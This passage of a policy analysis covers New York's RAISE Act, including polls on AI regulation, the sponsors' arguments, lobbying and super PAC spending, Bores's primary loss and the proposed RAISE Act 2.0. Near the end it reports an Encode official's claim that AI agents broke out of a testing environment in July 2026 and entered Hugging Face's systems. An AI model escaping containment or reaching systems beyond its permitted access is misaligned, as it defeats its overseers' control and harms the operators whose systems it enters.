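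The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) leads with a higher number, 78 percent for mandatory standards against 8 percent for no regulation. The report says that its central questions included the counterargument, but the question behind this figure didn't. Its wording presented the standards as a way to help stop AI from being used to make bioweapons, and mentioned no drawbacks. Across eight differently worded questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 percent, still a large majority, to 78 percent.

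The institute's respondents don't seem to have been unusually fearful. The institute found 56 percent more concerned than excited about AI and 18 percent more excited than concerned. Later that month, Pew Research Center (2026) found 52 percent more concerned, 9 percent more excited and 37 percent equally concerned and excited. The share more concerned in Pew's polls has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since 2023, so the wording probably matters more than the year between Beacon's poll and these newer ones.

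The AI Policy Institute found that only 16 percent of voters would stop states from regulating AI, while 20 percent would let states set their own rules. Half would let states act until Congress passes a federal law, which amounts to support for a law like New York's as a stopgap.

New Yorkers are much more divided about AI itself. In March 2026, Siena Research Institute (2026) asked 810 state residents about the use of AI "in all aspects of life". Forty-three percent said the disadvantages were too great, 37 percent said the advantages outweighed them, and 19 percent didn't know. Siena's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* also reports that two-thirds of the residents used AI chatbots, so most had some experience to base their answers on.

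This doesn't contradict Beacon, because Siena didn't ask about regulation, and people who like AI may still want companies to test it. Subgroup results from the two surveys suggest that opinions of AI and of the bill may be fairly separate. Black New Yorkers were more positive about AI than white or Latino residents in Siena's survey, with 50 percent seeing more advantages, and they were also the bill's strongest supporters in Beacon's. Independents and members of smaller parties were more negative about AI than Democrats or Republicans, yet unaffiliated voters supported the bill least. These groups are small and the two polls define them slightly differently, but the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if people supported the RAISE Act simply because they disliked AI.

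## How Gounardes and Bores used this support

Between the vote in June 2025 and the signing in December, Gounardes and Bores argued for the bill in press releases, interviews and opinion articles. Their four main arguments were that experts were warning of a disaster, companies were accepting similar rules elsewhere, the public wanted the bill, and money was driving the opposition.

### Experts are warning of a disaster

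Sam Altman had said that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant", and that the world wasn't taking such warnings seriously. On July 31, in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), the sponsors answered that he was right. Laid out in steps, their argument ran like this:

1. The people who know AI best, including developers, scientists and "the literal godfathers of AI", warn that it could help someone make a biological weapon, launch a devastating cyberattack or commit severe financial crimes.
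2. A government should act on a credible warning like that before the disaster happens.
3. The RAISE Act would make the disaster less likely.
4. New York should therefore enact it.

Nearly all the evidence in the statement supported step 1. The "godfathers" of AI usually means Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, but LeCun didn't share the fear. Bores was more precise in November, when he referred to two godfathers in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025).

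The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, challenged steps 2 and 3. It told Hochul that the bill lacked "a concrete benefit to public welfare" and any "demonstrated urgency", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published in October 2025.

To argue for urgency, the sponsors quoted a report's warning that the chance to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely". Bores told Tech Brew that if governments wait, companies' habits become harder to change and lawmakers end up adding rules 15 years late, as with social media. This is a decent reason to pass some law early, but it is little help in choosing which one.

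On the bill's benefit, Bores replied that the two godfathers of AI and many academics "support the details of the bill". He had sent drafts to all the major developers in August and December 2024, and he took more comments after publishing the bill in March 2025, though a company that suggested edits was not thereby endorsing the bill. The experts had a detailed text to assess, so their support means more than agreement with a slogan would.

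In a May 12 statement, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), the sponsors had also cited scientists' warnings to oppose a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, adding that AI systems can "fail, discriminate, manipulate". Those risks are a fair reason to let states legislate, though the RAISE Act itself does nothing about discrimination.

### Companies already accept similar rules

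Many developers had signed the European Union's code of practice, and the sponsors concluded in their August 21 statement for the New York State Senate that the idea that developers couldn't follow such rules "was always a lie". On September 29 they responded to the signing of SB 53 by saying, in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), that California had shown that safeguards were "both necessary and possible".

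This argument works for the requirements the rules share, mainly published safety plans and incident reports. It doesn't show that the release ban was workable, because SB 53 had no such ban.

This argument also raises an awkward question about what the law adds if the companies already do these things. Bores sometimes made the problem worse by stressing how little he was asking for. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that he told CNBC "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law".

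Bores gave his full answer that autumn in an article, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, which describes two companies. Company A spends six months testing a new model for safety. Company B spends three months and launches first, so Company A loses market share and cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. Neither company wants to cause harm, but the more careful one loses market share. A legal minimum removes the reward for cutting tests, whereas a company can drop a voluntary promise when a rival pulls ahead.

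This is the sponsors' best argument, and it answers the objection about voluntary commitments. It is less clear that the bill supplied the minimum. The June text set no testing period and let each company write its own safety plan, so companies under pressure could have competed by writing weaker plans. Two provisions made this harder. The plan had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk, and the release ban applied regardless of what the company wrote in its plan. The December deal removed the ban and gave companies much more control over their own standards.

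In May 2026 Gounardes introduced S10456, apparently to address the gap. The bill would have the new state office set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026).

The comparison with California then caused the sponsors a different problem. In September they had said that RAISE, "like California's new law", did one simple and crucial thing, and that the two states could create a "de facto national standard". In December, Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC used the same phrase to defend Hochul's rewrite, according to Fox News. The sponsors had meant California's example as a reason to sign their bill, but anyone who had heard for months that the two laws did the same thing could reasonably ask why New York needed different wording.

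### The public wants it

The sponsors relied less on public opinion than their allies did. Their August statement said people want AI to improve their lives and not put them at risk, and in November Bores said majorities in both parties were worried about AI. The press releases of June 12, July 31, August 21, September 29 and December 19 don't mention the 84 percent poll. Transformer, among others, cited the figure alongside Hinton's name as a sign of broad support.

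Gounardes and Bores used polling to argue that representatives should do what their voters want. This worked as an argument against a veto, but it gave them no good reply once Hochul proposed dropping the release ban, because no pollster had asked voters about the ban.

### Money is behind the opposition

The July 31 statement accused "Big Tech and venture capitalists" of paying for a disinformation campaign. By October, Bores was comparing the bill's opponents to Big Tobacco and Big Oil. He told Transformer that groups which have lost the debate "just want to carpet bomb the legislative process with money".

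There was certainly money. The American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. Transformer went through the disclosure and advertising records:

- The group signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. One of them offered "hyperlocal activation services", meaning that the lobbying firm would recruit people and organize petitions.
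- It spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, which appeared more than six million times.
- It spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook ads, some of which gave viewers a form letter to send to Hochul.

The super PAC Leading the Future promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections, and in November 2025 it named Bores as its first target. Fox News reported Bores as saying that he was the target of a $100 million ad campaign, but that was the group's budget for the whole country. It spent about $8 million against him over most of a year. In a New York State Senate release on the day the bill was signed, its sponsors said that opponents had "spent millions" against it. That may be true if every company's lobbying is counted, but the American Innovators Network's recorded spending was far lower.

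None of this shows that the opponents were wrong. A funder's motive is a good reason to check a claim, to give little weight to claims that nobody can check, and to discount form letters from either side. But an argument that anyone can examine should be judged on its reasoning, whoever funded it. The American Innovators Network had an obvious interest in saying that the bill would do little for children's safety, but it was roughly right about chatbots.

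Bores argued better than this when he answered an objection on its merits. Leading the Future, a super PAC, complained of a "patchwork" of state laws. Bores agreed with Tech Brew that having 50 different sets of rules forever would be bad, and said he would count it as a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. He argued that states can try things out and fix them quickly, and that Congress can then copy what works. This answers the patchwork argument regardless of how much money the super PAC has.

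The charge applied to both sides. Bores held a fundraiser for Hochul while she was deciding what to do with his bill. It raised $250,000, about as much as the American Innovators Network's lobbying contracts were worth. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that, on the other side, Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, also held fundraisers for her. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that she had let the bill sit for months to collect from both camps.

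Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on the governor's decisions. That doesn't settle the question, since a governor's office would say so whether or not it was true. But there is no direct evidence against the denial, and the sponsors could hardly argue that only their opponents' donations influenced her.

### Seatbelts, asbestos and Wall Street

The sponsors changed their comparisons to suit the audience. On the day the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes asked the public whether they would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. A newspaper article written with a union president compared the bill to a building code. In *Transformer*, which covers AI policy, Bores compared it to New York's cybersecurity laws.

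| Comparison | Audience | How well it fits the June text |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelts and airbags | The general public | Poorly: the government sets standards for seatbelts, while AI companies would write their own safety plans |
| Building codes, asbestos and lead inspections | Newspaper readers and public employees | Poorly: the sponsors had already dropped outside audits |
| Cybersecurity laws | People who follow AI policy | Fairly well: companies write a security program, keep to it and report breaches |

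Bores and Spence (2025) compared the bill to building codes in *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, published on November 14. They said that rules of this kind make progress possible, because codes make sure that buildings are safe without stopping construction. They also called the bill the equivalent of asbestos and lead inspections, a safeguard that "few could criticize in good faith".

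The asbestos comparison is a natural one for the head of a public employees' union. But an asbestos inspection matters because someone other than the builder does it, and by November no one except the developer had to test the model. The comparison would have suited the March version, which included a yearly auditor. The line about good faith was also unfair to the AI Alliance, whose concern about open models was serious.

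The cybersecurity comparison is stronger. Bores pointed out that New York had imposed security rules on financial institutions in 2017 and on any business handling New Yorkers' data in 2019, and that Wall Street "did not relocate to Delaware". This is good evidence that such rules don't drive an industry out, but little evidence of how well they would work on AI, since companies know far more about stopping data theft than about measuring whether a model could help cause a pandemic.

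### Did the support secure the law?

Two outcomes suggest that this support helped. Hochul didn't veto the bill, although the tech industry groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress had asked her to. She also made concessions after her December 9 draft, which she had at first treated as a best offer. Besides the faster reporting and the new office, the sponsors won some smaller changes. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that companies would have to explain how they "handle" risks, whereas under her draft they would only have had to explain how they "approach" them. Legislative leaders could more easily hold out for such changes with a nearly unanimous Senate vote, famous scientists and a favorable poll behind them.

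The changes to the bill are the main evidence on the other side. Supporters who had asked for the June text didn't get it. Axios reported that tech lobbyists had negotiated to bring the bill closer to SB 53, and they mostly got their way. Sources told Lapowsky that Hochul's first draft went even further than Tech:NYC had asked.

Hochul might also have signed something without any campaign. In October, insiders told Transformer that an outright veto was unlikely, especially now that California had acted. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which gave Hochul, a Democrat, a reason to sign one. When she did, she contrasted herself with a federal government that she said didn't care about protecting people from AI.

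Nobody outside the governor's office can know how she weighed all this. Bores told *Rolling Stone* that he had taken the super PAC's campaign against him as "a message to the governor" that she might be next. One of Lapowsky's sources had the same "gut reaction", that the super PAC had scared her. The timing is consistent with that, since the first attack ad came out in the week of her rewrite, more than six months before the primary. But it is also consistent with her simply preferring California's wording, and her stated reason was that the bill was too vague.

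The support probably made the bill harder to veto and strengthened the legislature's negotiating position in the last ten days. The backers can fairly claim some credit for New York having a law, but much less for what it requires, since their support didn't save the ban, the compute-cost threshold or the larger fines.

### Bores runs for Congress

Bores then campaigned on the issue in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. He had told Tech Brew that the Democratic candidates would vote alike on most things and that AI would set him apart. AI did set him apart, though the super PACs contributed a good deal to that.

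Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member whom Nadler had endorsed, by 35 percent to 39, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came third with 11 percent. Despite the $250,000 fundraiser, Hochul endorsed Lasher, who had once worked for her, and stood beside him at his victory party.

Money can't easily explain the result, because outside groups spent about the same on each side. Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against Bores, while super PACs with links to Anthropic and one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent about $18 million for him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million for Lasher. The spending also undercuts the sponsors' earlier charge, because by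 June more AI money was going to support the RAISE Act's author than to oppose him.

Manhattan didn't vote against regulating AI, either. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from them when it came to protecting children. The race couldn't test whether voters liked the law, because both front-runners promised to be tough and Lasher had the endorsements of Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg. But the result does suggest that having written the law was not enough to win a seat, which is some evidence against Beacon's finding that 64 percent would be more likely to vote for a supporter of the bill.

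Hochul signed another of Bores's AI bills that October. The bill, which he sponsored with State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, prohibits companion chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm in users under 18, BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reported. That bill is much closer to what many of the parents behind the December letter wanted than anything in the RAISE Act.

### RAISE Act 2.0

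By then, Hochul had moved some way toward the sponsors' position. On September 21, 2026, she said New York was exploring "kill switches", which would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this a significant about-face for a governor who had watered down the original bill.

Gounardes and Jordan Wright introduced RAISE Act 2.0 about a month later. It would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, whether or not they have any revenue. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, and BKReader give its main provisions:

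- Developers would report every quarter on their computing resources and on how much of their AI research they have automated, including any use of models to speed up work on the next ones.
- They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in risk or in research automation.
- Independent examiners with a state license would evaluate companies' safety practices, and risk assessments would take place every 90 days.
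- The state's new AI office could limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research, when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
- The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including the use of a model in New York.
- Fines would reach $1 million per day for a first violation and $3 million per day after that.

Much of this is a stronger version of the 2025 bill, though the power to limit computing is new. The examiners replace the auditors that the sponsors gave up in June 2025, and a spending threshold would again cover rich laboratories that have no products to sell.

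Gounardes now bases his case for the RAISE Act less on what scientists predict and more on what has already gone wrong. In 2025 Bores described letting companies design their own safety plans, then requiring them to follow those plans, as "light-touch". Gounardes now says that "we can't trust Big Tech companies to regulate themselves" and wants to "rein in the AI arms race".

Encode backs the new bill for similar reasons. Its director of state policy, Ben Snyder, told Fox-Sowell that every major frontier company had seen its models do things they weren't supposed to. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside researchers had only a few days to investigate and limited access to company information. Snyder wants examiners who know enough to question a company's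 claims "without companies being able to run circles around them".

The incident is a strong argument for outside examiners, because it shows the problem they are meant to fix, but a weaker one for letting a state office cap computing power. A standard of "when necessary" to reduce catastrophic risk is about as open-ended as "unreasonable risk" was, and Hochul objected to the first bill because it lacked specificity. New York's power over companies in California would also be more doubtful for a limit on training than for a duty to publish a plan.

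In early November 2026, the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. New York's two-year legislative session ends in December, so unless both houses pass the bill before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.
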